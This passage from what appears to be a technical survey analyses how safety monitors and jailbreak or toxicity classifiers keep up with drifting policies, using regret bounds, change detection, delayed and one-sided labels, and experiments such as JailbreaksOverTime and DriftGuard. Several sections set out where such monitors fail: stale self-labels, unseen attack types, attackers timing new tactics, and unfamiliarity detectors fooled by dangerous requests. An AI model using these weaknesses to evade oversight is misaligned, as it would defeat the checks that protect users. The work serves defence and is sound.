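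More exactly, the algorithm uses the largest $m$ for which some rule makes fewer than $K\left(d\ln\frac{m'}{d} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$ mistakes on the last $m'$ examples, for every $m'$ up to $m$. Here $K$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. (The logarithms count as 1 when they would be smaller.) An example's staleness is the sum of the limits $\Delta_t$ on all the changes since it arrived. Let $A_m$ be the average staleness of the last $m$ examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the current round is of order

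$$\min_{m} \left[ A_m + \frac{1}{m}\left(d \ln\frac{m}{d} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right) \right],$$

where $m$ can be any window length up to the whole history, and the second term is the estimation error.

Suppose the policy's one revision changes 1 per cent of labels and comes after the monitor has handled many requests. Just after the revision, a long window has an average staleness of at most 1 per cent, while a window that starts at the revision has far too few examples. The short window's estimation error is about $20/n$ after $n$ more requests, so it falls to 1 per cent at $n = 2{,}000$. Constants and logarithms aside, the bound therefore peaks near 1 per cent and then falls, reaching 0.1 per cent 20,000 requests after the revision.

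The proof requires a large constant, though, with $K$ at least 145. With $d = 20$, the limit on mistakes then exceeds $m'$ for every window of up to about 20,000 examples, so a rule could mislabel all of them and still pass. An operator would have to choose a smaller $K$ by experiment and would lose the guarantee.

The bound also implies that if the total drift $\sum_t \Delta_t$ grows more slowly than $T$, so does the expected number of mistakes. For example, if a policy changes ever more slowly, with $\Delta_t = 1/t$, the expected number of mistakes is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, up to logarithms. Hanneke and colleagues prove that total drift must grow more slowly than $T$ for this to happen with linear classifiers in two dimensions and evenly spread inputs. In their proof, a coin flip in each round decides whether the rule turns slightly or stays the same. The learner can't predict the flip,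 so the expected number of mistakes in each round is at least some fraction of that round's drift.

### Wrong labels

When some labels are wrong, even the best rule disagrees with some examples, so we measure the monitor's excess error over that rule. If the label errors can follow any pattern, the estimation error rises from $d/m$ to about $\sqrt{d/m}$. Balancing this with $m\Delta$ gives a window of $(d/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ examples and an excess error of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. In the running example, the window grows from 1,400 to 5,800 examples, and the excess error rises from 1.4 to 5.8 per cent.

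Random labelling mistakes are less harmful. In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) study labels that are wrong independently of one another, each with a probability of at most $\eta < 1/2$ that can depend on the request. They prove that a learner can then achieve an excess error of order $\sqrt{d\Delta/(1-2\eta)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\eta = 0.1$ this is about 1.6 per cent, only slightly more than with correct labels. A labelling team that consistently misreads a clause doesn't fit this model, because it mislabels some requests with a probability close to 1.

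The learner that achieves this rate is not efficient. For linear classifiers whose inputs all lie at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, Ma and colleagues give an efficient algorithm with error at most $\eta$ plus order $\Delta^{1/3}/\gamma$. It runs a gradient method on the first half of each batch of examples to produce candidate classifiers, then uses the second half to pick the best one. The monitor uses that classifier throughout the next batch. At $\Delta = 0.00001$, the prescribed batch has about 50,000 examples, during which half of all labels could change. The guarantee therefore becomes informative only at a much lower drift rate.

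Ma and colleagues also give evidence that efficient algorithms can't improve on the power $\Delta^{1/3}$. They prove that low-degree polynomial tests, which cover many known methods, can't detect the drift in a certain family of examples. Extending this result to all efficient algorithms requires an unproven conjecture.

Hanneke and colleagues' method for unknown drift relies on correct labels, since it treats every misfit as a sign of drift. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed this restriction. Their algorithm never estimates the drift rate. It starts with a window of one example and repeatedly asks whether doubling the window would help:

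1. For every rule, compare its error rate on the last $r$ examples with its error rate on the last $2r$.
2. If the largest difference is at most $4S(r)$, where $S(r)$ is the expected size of random fluctuations, double $r$ and repeat.
3. Otherwise stop, and learn from the last $r$ examples.

The algorithm reverses the labels of the newest $r$ examples and looks for the rule that makes the fewest errors on all $2r$ examples, so it doesn't need to check the rules one at a time. A rule that does well on this altered data fits the older labels and contradicts the newer ones, which suggests that the criterion has changed.

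Let $D_r$ be the largest difference between any rule's error rate now and its error rate at some point in the last $r$ rounds. Apart from a very small logarithmic term, the excess error is of order

$$\min_{r \le T} \left[ \sqrt{\frac{d}{r}} + D_r \right],$$

and Mazzetto and Upfal prove that no algorithm can improve on this order. It can be much better than $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$, because a rule can change in every round without going anywhere. Suppose two teams of labellers take alternate requests and apply standards that differ on one request in 100,000. The drift rate is 0.00001, but $D_r$ never exceeds that figure either. The monitor can learn from all 4.12 million examples, with an excess error of order 0.2 per cent instead of 5.8.

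The test is slow to detect a real revision. Suppose a revision changes 10 per cent of labels. The last $2r$ examples include the last $r$, so the two error rates differ by at most 5 percentage points. With $S(r) = \sqrt{20/r}$, a difference of that size exceeds $4S(r)$ only after 128,000 examples, or nearly 13 days at 10,000 a day. Until then, the monitor may learn from labels from both before and after the revision.

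Later work relaxes other assumptions. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) considers the simpler task of estimating how often each outcome in a list occurs, and replaces the worst-case estimate of random fluctuations with one computed from the data. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) uses the votes of several unreliable label sources to choose the window.

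A window counts each example fully or not at all. Brock and Nagler (2026) analyse learners that give each example its own weight, so that old examples can count gradually less, in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*. If each example counts for 0.1 per cent less than the next newer one, the whole history carries about as much information as 2,000 equally weighted examples. Their bounds again separate a learning error from a drift error, and cover both smooth drift and abrupt breaks. The bounds also allow some dependence between examples, such as when one user sends many requests in a row.

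### Detecting a change and starting again

A fixed window suits steady drift but discards useful data when the rule is stable. With a window of 1,414 examples and $d = 20$, the estimation error stays near 1.4 per cent even if the rule hasn't changed for a year. If the monitor instead keeps every example until it detects a change, its error falls like $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples since the last restart.

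Some methods combine windows with change detection. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes ADWIN, an algorithm by Bifet and Gavaldà whose window grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they don't.

When the labels were correct, an empty list of rules proved that the criterion had changed. If labels can be wrong, the monitor needs a statistical test, which it must repeat after every request. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes the general form of such a test. The operator computes a score $Z_t$ after each interaction, combines the scores so far into a statistic $W_t$, and raises an alarm at the first round in which $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $b$.

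A classic statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954. Suppose the monitor normally disagrees with reviewers on 1 per cent of requests, and the operator wants to know if this rises to 3 per cent. The statistic starts at zero and changes after each request:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + g_t), \qquad g_t = \begin{cases} \ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} \approx 1.10 & \text{after a disagreement} \\[2pt] \ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx -0.02 & \text{after an agreement.} \end{cases}$$

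At a 1 per cent disagreement rate, the average step is negative, so the statistic keeps falling back to zero. At 3 per cent, it rises by an average of about 0.013 per request, so the delay before the alarm grows in proportion to the threshold $b$. But the average time until a false alarm is at least $e^b$ requests, so raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer much faster than it lengthens the delay.

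At 10,000 requests a day, setting $b = 12.6$ guarantees an average of at least a month between false alarms, and the alarm comes about 960 requests after a real change. Raising $b$ to 15.1 increases the guaranteed average to a year and the delay to about 1,150 requests, which is still less than three hours.

Small changes take much longer to detect. If the disagreement rate rises only from 1 to 1.2 per cent, a detector tuned to that change, and still limited to one false alarm a year, needs about 80,000 requests, or eight days, to detect it. The small change also causes more mistakes before the alarm, about 160 compared with 23 for the large one.

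Even a correct alarm may not justify starting from scratch. With $d = 20$, relearning the rule leads to on the order of 140 mistakes over the next 10,000 requests, while keeping a rule that is wrong on an extra 0.2 per cent of them adds only 20. Restarting results in fewer total mistakes only after nine or ten days. If the criterion drifts steadily, it will have moved again by then, and a window is the better choice.

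This form of CUSUM requires knowing both disagreement rates in advance. *Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts* (Markovich and Puchkin, 2024) avoids this requirement by running exponential weights and Fixed Share side by side. Its statistic is the total loss of exponential weights minus that of Fixed Share. This difference stays small while one expert remains the best, and grows after a change because only Fixed Share adapts quickly.

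The earlier example of rules A and B shows how this would work with labels. After B replaces A, Fixed Share needs at most about 580 requests to move most of its weight to B. From then on, exponential weights makes about one more mistake than Fixed Share in every ten requests. The alarm therefore comes at most about 780 requests after the change with a threshold of 20, and at most about 980 with a threshold of 40.

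Markovich and Puchkin's own version compares infinitely many experts under a quadratic loss and is designed to detect any change in the distribution of the data. In their experiments, it outperformed a detector built on Follow the Leading History. If an operator applied it to requests without labels, it would detect input shift but miss a change in the rule that left the distribution of requests unchanged.

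### What to do after an alarm

An alarm based on disagreements doesn't show what caused it either, since the disagreement rate also rises when users start to send harder requests. Reviewers can check whether the criterion has changed by relabelling a random sample of old requests. If the criterion now gives a different label to 1 per cent of all old requests, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A labelling mistake can look like a change in the criterion, so the reviewers should check each changed label twice.

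An alarm also means that any statistical guarantee obtained before the change may no longer hold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a monitor that checks a language model's output during generation and stops the model when a safety score falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on $n$ labelled outputs so that the monitor stops at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of safe outputs on average. This guarantee requires the labelled outputs to come from the same distribution as those in deployment. After a revision of the safety criterion, some outputs that were labelled safe no longer count as safe, so the old calibration set no longer represents the safe outputs in deployment.

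Xie concludes that the operator may need to suspend such guarantees after an alarm and rebuild them under the new conditions. In the meantime, the operator could fall back on a simpler system, send cases to human reviewers or switch off the affected feature. Xie also recommends designing calibration and change detection together, so that the detector monitors the quantity the guarantee covers. The article is a discussion piece and doesn't test these proposals.

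Rebuilding takes time because the old labels no longer count. In the method of Schirmer and colleagues, the threshold has to satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the share of safe calibration outputs that the monitor would stop. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is impossible with fewer than 99 safe outputs labelled under the new rule, even if the monitor stops none of them.

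## Late, missing and one-sided labels

The worst-case bounds for tracking, adaptive and dynamic regret assume that the monitor receives the correct label under the current rule right after every prediction. In practice, reviewers may take days to label a request, keep applying last month's policy, or never see the requests the monitor blocks.

### Labels that arrive late

After an unannounced change, a monitor whose labels arrive $D$ rounds late makes $D+1$ predictions before it receives any label under the new rule. With immediate labels, it makes only one. At 10,000 requests a day and a one-day delay, a revision that changes a tenth of the labels on ordinary traffic causes about 1,000 mistakes before the first new label arrives. An attacker who sends only requests on which the two rules disagree can cause 10,000.

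Delay also slows down the learning that follows. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, show how to convert any algorithm for immediate labels. For a constant delay, $D+1$ copies of the algorithm take turns, so each copy has the label for its last prediction before it has to predict again. If the original algorithm has a regret bound of $f(T)$, the copies together have a bound of

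$$(D+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{T}{D+1}\right).$$

When $f$ grows with $\sqrt{T}$, this multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{D+1}$. For a fixed comparator, no algorithm can do better in the worst case, because an adversary can keep the losses the same for $D+1$ rounds and change them just as the labels arrive.

Each time the rule changes, every copy has to find the new one separately. In the running example of 4.12 million replies, four revisions and 100 experts, a delay of 10,000 rounds raises Fixed Share's bound on extra mistakes from about 13,000 to about 970,000, or 23 per hundred replies.

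Late labels do much less harm on ordinary traffic than in the worst case. Joulani and colleagues found that when outcomes are random draws from a fixed distribution, delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it. The added regret is on the order of the largest number of labels outstanding at any one time. For a monitor that nobody is attacking, the estimate of 1,000 mistakes per revision is therefore a better guide than the worst-case bound.

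The delays can also vary. If they are independent draws with a mean of 10,000 rounds, the expected maximum number of outstanding labels over 4.12 million rounds is at most about 10,800, even if a few labels take months. This bound requires the delays to be independent of the monitor's predictions, and they aren't if reviewers handle flagged requests first.

Running ten thousand copies of the algorithm is wasteful because each learns only from its own labels. *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback* (2019) therefore also considers a version of Fixed Share that doesn't replicate the algorithm, and *Anomaly detection with superexperts under delayed feedback* adapts both Fixed Share and Variable Share to late labels.

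For monitors with adjustable parameters, *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that takes one gradient step for each label, in order of arrival. Like Ader, it runs copies with different step sizes, so the operator doesn't need to know the path length. Its dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{dT(1+P_T)}$, where $d$ is the longest delay (an immediate label counts as 1). Wan, Yao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this order in the worst case.

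If labels arrive in the order of the requests, the regret bound depends on the average delay $\bar{d}$ instead of the longest delay $d$. For the threshold that moves five times, an average delay of 100 rounds multiplies the bound for the best single step size by ten, from about 245 to 2,450. If labels arrive out of order, the monitor may apply a correction meant for an earlier position of the comparator. This adds at most $2dGP_T$ to the regret, which is 1,000 in this example if the slowest label takes 1,000 rounds. Reviewing the oldest requests first avoids this extra term.

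### Labels that follow the old rule

A stale label arrives on time but is based on a rule that is no longer in force. Suppose that reviewers give $w$ stale labels during a run, and that the monitor's tracking regret against the true criterion, measured on the labels as received, is at most $R$. The true criterion disagrees with the $w$ stale labels, so the monitor disagrees with at most $w + R$ of the received labels. At worst, the monitor also agrees with every stale label, which adds $w$ mistakes that can't be detected from the received labels. The monitor therefore makes at most $2w + R$ mistakes under the true criterion.

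If the labelling team moves to the new guidelines over ten days, and the old and new rules disagree on 1,000 requests a day, the team produces about 5,000 stale labels per revision. A monitor that always matched the majority of reviewers would get the disputed requests wrong for the first five days, also making about 5,000 mistakes. During those five days its measured error rate would never exceed 5 per cent, but its true error rate would be 10 per cent.

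Restarting the monitor on the date of the revision can make things worse, because the operator throws away the old examples and the monitor then relearns the old rule from stale labels. The halving algorithm can delete the new rule from its list after a single stale label.

Two remedies change the labels without changing the algorithm. The first is to record which version of the policy the reviewer applied. The protocol of Joulani and colleagues already attaches a time stamp to each label so that the algorithm can match it to the right prediction. If the policy changes between July and August, the time stamp is not enough, because a reviewer who judges a July request in August may apply either version. With the version recorded, the monitor can ignore labels made under old policies, so that it has missing labels instead of wrong ones.

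On the first day of the changeover, only about 500 of 10,000 labels would remain. They would also be a biased sample if the first reviewers to switch specialise in certain topics. Reviewers can also record the wrong version, ticking the box for the new one while still judging by the old one. The operator could check for this by mixing in requests whose correct label is known to have changed with the revision.

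The second remedy is to relabel old requests under the new text before it takes effect, so the change must be announced in advance. If a risk score has 1,024 possible cut-offs and the labels are correct, a binary search can find the new cut-off with ten suitable old requests, and the monitor makes no mistakes on live traffic. For a richer set of rules with VC dimension $d = 20$, relabelling a random sample of about 2,000 requests brings the error to the order of 1 per cent.

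Relabelled requests are suitable for training the monitor but not for scoring its past performance. If the developer banned something in August, the monitor did not make a mistake by allowing it in July.

### Labels for a random sample

Few operators can afford to have people check every reply. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, analyse the simplest way to save labels. The learner asks for a label in each round with probability $Q/T$, independently of everything else, and updates only in those rounds. If the original algorithm has regret at most $R(Q)$ over $Q$ rounds, the new one has expected regret of at most

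$$\frac{T}{Q}\, R(Q).$$

The labelled rounds are a random sample, so their regret can be scaled up to estimate the regret on the whole run. The theorem concerns a fixed comparator, but the argument also works for Fixed Share, since a sample can't contain more switches than the full run. If reviewers label a random 1 per cent of the 4.12 million replies, the bound rises about ninefold, from 13,000 extra mistakes to about 115,000, or 2.8 per hundred replies.

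A system that chooses its own outputs may need no verdicts on them. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) studies a generator that must produce valid items and sees only one new valid example per round. The generator gives a weight to each of $N$ candidate sets of valid items and outputs the unseen item whose sets have the most total weight. It then sets the weight of every set that excludes the new example to zero, and doubles the weight of every set that includes the example but excludes its own output. Doubling never adds more weight than the deletions remove, because the generator chose the unseen item with the most weight. The total weight therefore never grows, while the true set's weight doubles with every mistake, so the generator makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes.

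This bound also requires a fixed target, because after a revision the newly valid set may already have weight zero. A monitor can't use the same method anyway, because it has to classify whatever request arrives.

### Blocked requests and apple tasting

Labels are rarely missing at random. If the monitor lets a request through, the outcome may show whether that was right, but a request it blocks may go unreviewed. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) introduced a model of this situation in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, in which a taster can tell whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it, and never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) give the example of a spam filter whose users never check the spam folder.

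Under these conditions, a monitor that uses the halving algorithm can keep wrongly blocking a kind of safe request, because it never receives a label that would correct the mistake. To discover such mistakes, it has to let through some requests that it predicts are unsafe.

Start with a deterministic algorithm for full labels that changes only after a mistake. Suppose it lets through at most $M_u$ unsafe requests and blocks at most $M_b$ safe ones. Whenever it would block a request, the monitor allows the request anyway with probability $p$ and looks at the label. It discovers each wrong block with probability $p$, so it makes fewer than $1/p$ further wrong blocks, on average, for each one it discovers. The tests let through at most $pT$ unsafe requests. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

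$$M_u + \frac{M_b}{p} + pT,$$

and $p = \sqrt{M_b/T}$ gives $M_u + 2\sqrt{T M_b}$. This is the bound that Raman and colleagues attribute to Helmbold and colleagues.

With 1,024 rules and full labels, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes, so $M_u$ and $M_b$ are both at most 10. Over 4.12 million requests, the one-sided bound is about 12,850. Half of that bound covers unsafe requests that the monitor deliberately lets through.

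Another strategy is to block a request only if every rule still on the list would block it. If the true rule is on the list, the monitor never blocks a safe request. Its only mistakes are letting unsafe requests through, which is the worse kind of error for most safety monitors. Each mistake removes at least one rule from the list, so with 1,024 rules the monitor makes at most 1,023 mistakes, however long it runs.

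For infinite sets of rules, Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule is perfect, the best expected number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows with $\sqrt{T}$, or grows with $T$. The $\sqrt{T}$ case doesn't occur with full labels. With one-sided labels, two sets of rules can both have Littlestone dimension 1 and still fall into different cases. If exactly one request is unsafe, but the monitor doesn't know which, it can allow everything and learn the rule from its first mistake. If exactly one request is safe, the monitor must keep testing requests that are almost certainly unsafe, and its mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$.

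The *effective width* $W$ separates the three cases. Its definition uses the trees that define the Littlestone dimension, except that each path ends once it contains $w$ "safe" labels. $W$ is the smallest $w$ for which these trees can't be arbitrarily deep. The best achievable number of mistakes is of order $\sqrt{(W-1)T}$, or constant if $W = 1$, which holds for every finite set of rules.

When labels can be wrong, one-sided feedback hardly changes the order of the regret bound. Raman and colleagues show that the best regret over $T$ requests lies between $\sqrt{dT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{dT\log T}$, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension. The constants still matter, because for $d = 10$ and 4.12 million requests the upper bound is about 75,000, compared with about 3,800 for exponential weights with full labels and 1,024 rules.

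The algorithms behind these bounds choose their tests at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a method without randomness that makes at most order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$ mistakes when some rule is always correct. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses which item from a finite set to judge next, as a monitor working through a backlog could.

All of these results assume a fixed rule or a fixed comparator, but a developer may revise the rule. If the developer prohibits something new, the monitor still allows it at first, and the resulting labels show the mistake. But if the developer permits something the monitor has been blocking, no label shows the change, so without tests the monitor may enforce the repealed prohibition forever. A monitor that receives every label learns new permissions faster than new prohibitions, but one-sided labels can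 reverse this.

The remedy is to send a random sample of blocked requests to reviewers. This is less risky than exploration in apple tasting, because a reviewer can read a blocked request without releasing it. The term $pT$ then represents hours of reviewers' work instead of unsafe requests let through. If a revision permits a category that makes up 1 per cent of 10,000 daily requests, the monitor wrongly blocks 100 requests a day. Reviewing a random 1 per cent of blocked requests finds one of these per day on average.

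### Seeing only the chosen action's loss

Under *bandit feedback*, the learner sees only the loss of the action it chose. A monitor with two labels can still infer the other loss, because if one label was wrong the other was right. This inference fails when the system can also give a partial answer, ask a question or pass the case to a person. For example, a complaint about a partial answer doesn't show how the user would have reacted to a refusal.

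Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), adapted exponential weights and the share update to this setting. Their algorithm, *Exp3.S*, works with rewards between 0 and 1 instead of losses and has two parameters, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$. For $K$ actions it runs as follows:

```
set w[i] = 1 for every action i
for each round:
    W = sum of all w
    for every i:  p[i] = (1-γ) * w[i] / W + γ / K
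    draw an action j with probabilities p, and receive its reward x
    for every i:
        estimate = x / p[i] if i = j, otherwise 0
        w[i] = w[i] * exp(γ * estimate / K) + e * α * W / K
```

Dividing the reward by the probability corrects for the missing observations. If the algorithm chooses an action one time in 50, it multiplies the reward by 50 when it does, so the estimate is right on average but varies a lot from round to round. The term $\gamma/K$ makes the algorithm try every action occasionally, and the last term serves the same purpose as the share update in Fixed Share.

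With $\alpha = 1/T$ and a suitable $\gamma$, the expected regret against any sequence of actions with at most $k$ switches is at most

$$2.63 \sqrt{KT\left((k+1)\ln(KT) + e\right)}.$$

The number of options appears outside the logarithm, but in Fixed Share's bound it appears only inside it. The table compares the two bounds for four switches, treating each action as an expert.

| Actions | Rounds | Every loss visible, Fixed Share | Only the chosen loss, Exp3.S |
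|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 461 | about 4,420 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 540 | more than 10,000 |
| 5 | 4.12 million | 11,700 | about 111,000 |
| 100 | 4.12 million | 13,000 | about 537,000 |

Part of the difference comes from loose constants, but the factor $\sqrt{K}$ is unavoidable. According to *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{SKT}$ in the worst case, where $S$ is the number of shifts. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) cites an upper bound of order $\sqrt{SKT\ln(KT/S)}$, which is slightly sharper than that of Auer and colleagues.

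Not knowing $k$ also weakens the bound more under bandit feedback than with full labels. If the operator tunes Exp3.S without knowing $k$, the bound grows with $k+1$ instead of $\sqrt{k+1}$. With full labels, coin betting achieves the $\sqrt{k+1}$ rate for every $k$ at once. For bandit feedback, *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits* (2021) reports that the best guarantee known at the time was of order $\sqrt{ST} + T^{3/4}$. With $S = 5$ segments and $T = 4.12$ million rounds, the first term is about 4,500 and the second about 91,000.

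The same paper cites a proof by Marinov and Zimmert that no algorithm can achieve $\sqrt{ST}$ for every $S$ if the adversary chooses when to switch after seeing the algorithm's actions. Roughly, the adversary can improve an action while the learner isn't trying it. Attackers can time a new tactic in response to what the learner does, though policy teams don't time their revisions this way.

### Errors that nobody can undo

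Even with perfect labels, a regret bound limits only a sum, in which a wrongly blocked recipe counts the same as a reply that helps someone build a weapon. Giving severe errors more weight doesn't solve this. Suppose letting an unsafe request through has a loss of 100 and blocking a safe one has a loss of 1. Fixed Share's bound grows with the maximum loss, from 540 to 54,000, which still allows 540 severe errors beyond the comparator's.

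Most of the algorithms so far also learn by making mistakes. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that has to try one to find out which is which cannot guarantee a good result. They therefore let the learner ask a *mentor*, who demonstrates the right action before the learner acts. A monitor would do this by holding a request until a reviewer has decided.

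The learner describes each situation by $n$ numbers and keeps a record of situations in which it asked for help. In each round it does the following:

1. Get a proposed action from an ordinary learning algorithm.
2. Find the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that action.
3. If it is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and add the situation to the record.
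4. Otherwise carry out the proposal.

The learner also asks in a small random share of rounds, so that the ordinary algorithm keeps learning.

The guarantee assumes *local generalization*, which means that taking the mentor's action from one situation and using it in another at distance $r$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $Lr$, compared with what the mentor would do there. A wrong proposal that passes the distance test therefore adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. If the ordinary algorithm makes at most $R$ wrong proposals, the total added risk is at most $L\varepsilon R$.

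The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class. This class needs finite Littlestone dimension if an adversary chooses the situations, or finite VC dimension if the situations are random enough that none is too likely. Writing $d$ for this dimension and choosing $\varepsilon$ to suit $T$, Plaut and colleagues obtain, for an adversary,

$$\text{added risk: order } L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\, d\log T, \qquad \text{questions: order } T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

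The learner's total added risk over all rounds, relative to the mentor's own risk, approaches zero as runs get longer, and so does the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question. This guarantee is much stronger than low average regret. Plaut and colleagues use it to show that any shortfall in the learner's average reward per round, compared with the mentor's, also approaches zero, even when some actions have permanent consequences, though the shortfall in total reward can still grow.

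The rates are slow, however. For 4.12 million requests, ignoring constants, the learner asks about 91,000 questions with $n = 1$, and the added risk is about 0.34 if $L = d = 1$. With $n = 20$, it asks about 2.9 million questions, or 70 per cent of all requests, and the risk bound exceeds 1, so it is useless. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that when $n$ is large, their bounds barely improve on asking every time, and suggest that starting with existing data could help.

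Local generalization is also a demanding assumption for text, since changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding would place two such requests far apart. The learner needs exact distances to earlier situations, though not the encoding. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem. An attacker would look for dangerous requests that the detector classifies as familiar.

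The guarantee doesn't cover a mentor whose standard changes. The danger of each action may vary from round to round, but the adversary fixes the mentor's policy before the first round. If a developer later prohibits a category of requests that the mentor used to allow, the record still contains the old approvals. New requests in that category look familiar, so the learner may allow them without asking the mentor.

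After an announced revision, the operator could clear the record and start again, or keep only the answers that the revision doesn't affect. Each new start has its own guarantee, and the risks from all the runs are added together. With $n = 1$ and five segments of equal length, the bound on the added risk is about 7.5 times as large as for a single run, ignoring logarithms, and the number of questions rises by about half.

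If the change is unannounced, the learner can discover it for familiar requests only through its random questions. With $n = 1$ and 4.12 million rounds, it asks a random question in about one round in 45, so the mentor would first see a disputed request after about 45 of them on average. Any disputed request the mentor doesn't see could cause irreversible harm.

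## Experiments on safety classifiers under change

Researchers who test safety classifiers under change have usually varied the requests and kept the policy fixed. In 2026, several groups instead tested classifiers on the same content under different policies.

### New jailbreaks under a fixed rule

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a language model give answers that its safety training should prevent. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary queries, dated from February to December 2023. The ordinary queries come from real users. To simulate daily use of jailbreaks, Piet and colleagues drew about 3,000 of them from a public website, ten per day, according to each prompt's popularity or how fast its popularity was rising. The speed of the drift therefore depends partly on their model of how people choose jailbreaks.

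A detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged for the next nine months. Its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent.

The next experiment tested *self-training*. Each week, the current detector labels that week's prompts, and the operator trains a new detector on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. Nobody labels anything by hand after the first month. When both detectors wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of ordinary queries, the fixed one missed about 4 per cent of jailbreaks over the remaining nine months, and the self-trained one missed 0.3 per cent. Weekly retraining on the true labels did no better than self-training. If the jailbreaks were spread evenly over the ten months, self-training reduced the number missed from about 150 to about 10.

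Self-training works here because each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. It works less well if the detector starts with too little data or is retrained too rarely. With only one week of initial data and a false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, weekly self-training detected 97.3 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8 per cent when the detector was retrained on true labels. Self-training every two months detected 95.5 per cent, the same as never retraining.

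The self-trained detector also did badly on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from its data. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 10 per cent of one kind and 14 per cent of the other. A separate monitor that tests a prompt's effect on a model's replies caught 51 and 79 per cent, respectively. The main experiment assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so it doesn't cover the adaptive attackers that the worst-case bounds allow for.

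### Self-labels carry the old rule

Piet and colleagues call the change in their data concept drift, but they measured input shift, because they assume that the correct label of a given prompt never changes. Self-training depends on this assumption.

Suppose a developer prohibits a category that makes up 1 per cent of 10,000 daily requests. The detector still labels those 100 requests safe, and the operator adds them to the training data with that label each day. After 103 days, the average interval between updates of the Model Spec, the data contains 10,300 such examples. It has none labelled under the new rule, so each new version of the detector learns the old rule again. Each version matches the detector-generated labels almost perfectly but misses 100 prohibited requests a day.

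These labels are stale, and their number grows linearly with the number of rounds, so the earlier bound of $2w + R$ mistakes for $w$ stale labels also grows linearly. A CUSUM alarm based on disagreements between the monitor and its labels would not go off, because the monitor produced the labels.

A few human labels may not be enough to correct this. If reviewers label a random 1 per cent of requests and the detector labels the rest, about one disputed request a day enters the training data with the new label and 99 enter with the old one. The operator would have to give the human labels much more weight or delete the detector's own labels in the affected category.

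Retraining on human labels alone can also be slow if the operator keeps all the old data, as Piet and colleagues do. After six months under the old rule, the new labels on disputed requests take another six months to outnumber the old ones. Relabelling the old examples or training only on a window of recent data avoids this delay.

### DriftGuard

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) study when to update a classifier of toxic comments and which examples to use. Their system compares a recent batch of comments with a reference batch in five ways:

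- how far the distribution of short character sequences has moved;
- how common attacks on people's identity are;
- how uncertain the classifier is;
- how much toxicity the classifier predicts;
- what share of all comments are toxic ones that the classifier misses.

If any measure rises above its threshold, the system updates the classifier on 800 recent examples. It aims to fill 60 per cent of the set with toxic comments that the classifier is likely to miss and 25 per cent with harmless ones that it is likely to flag. The rest are uncertain cases.

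Xin and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, they trained the classifier on older posts from the Civil Comments collection and tested it on 6,500 posts from 2017. In the second, they trained it on the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments and tested it on 3,000 examples from DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers. They compared their method with leaving the classifier unchanged and with updating it on 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless.

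| Test data | Update | Toxic comments detected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | Random examples | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | Selected examples | 87.8% | 83.3% |
| DynaHate | None | 71.1% | 55.7% |
| DynaHate | Random examples | 81.7% | 58.6% |
| DynaHate | Selected examples | 85.2% | 60.1% |

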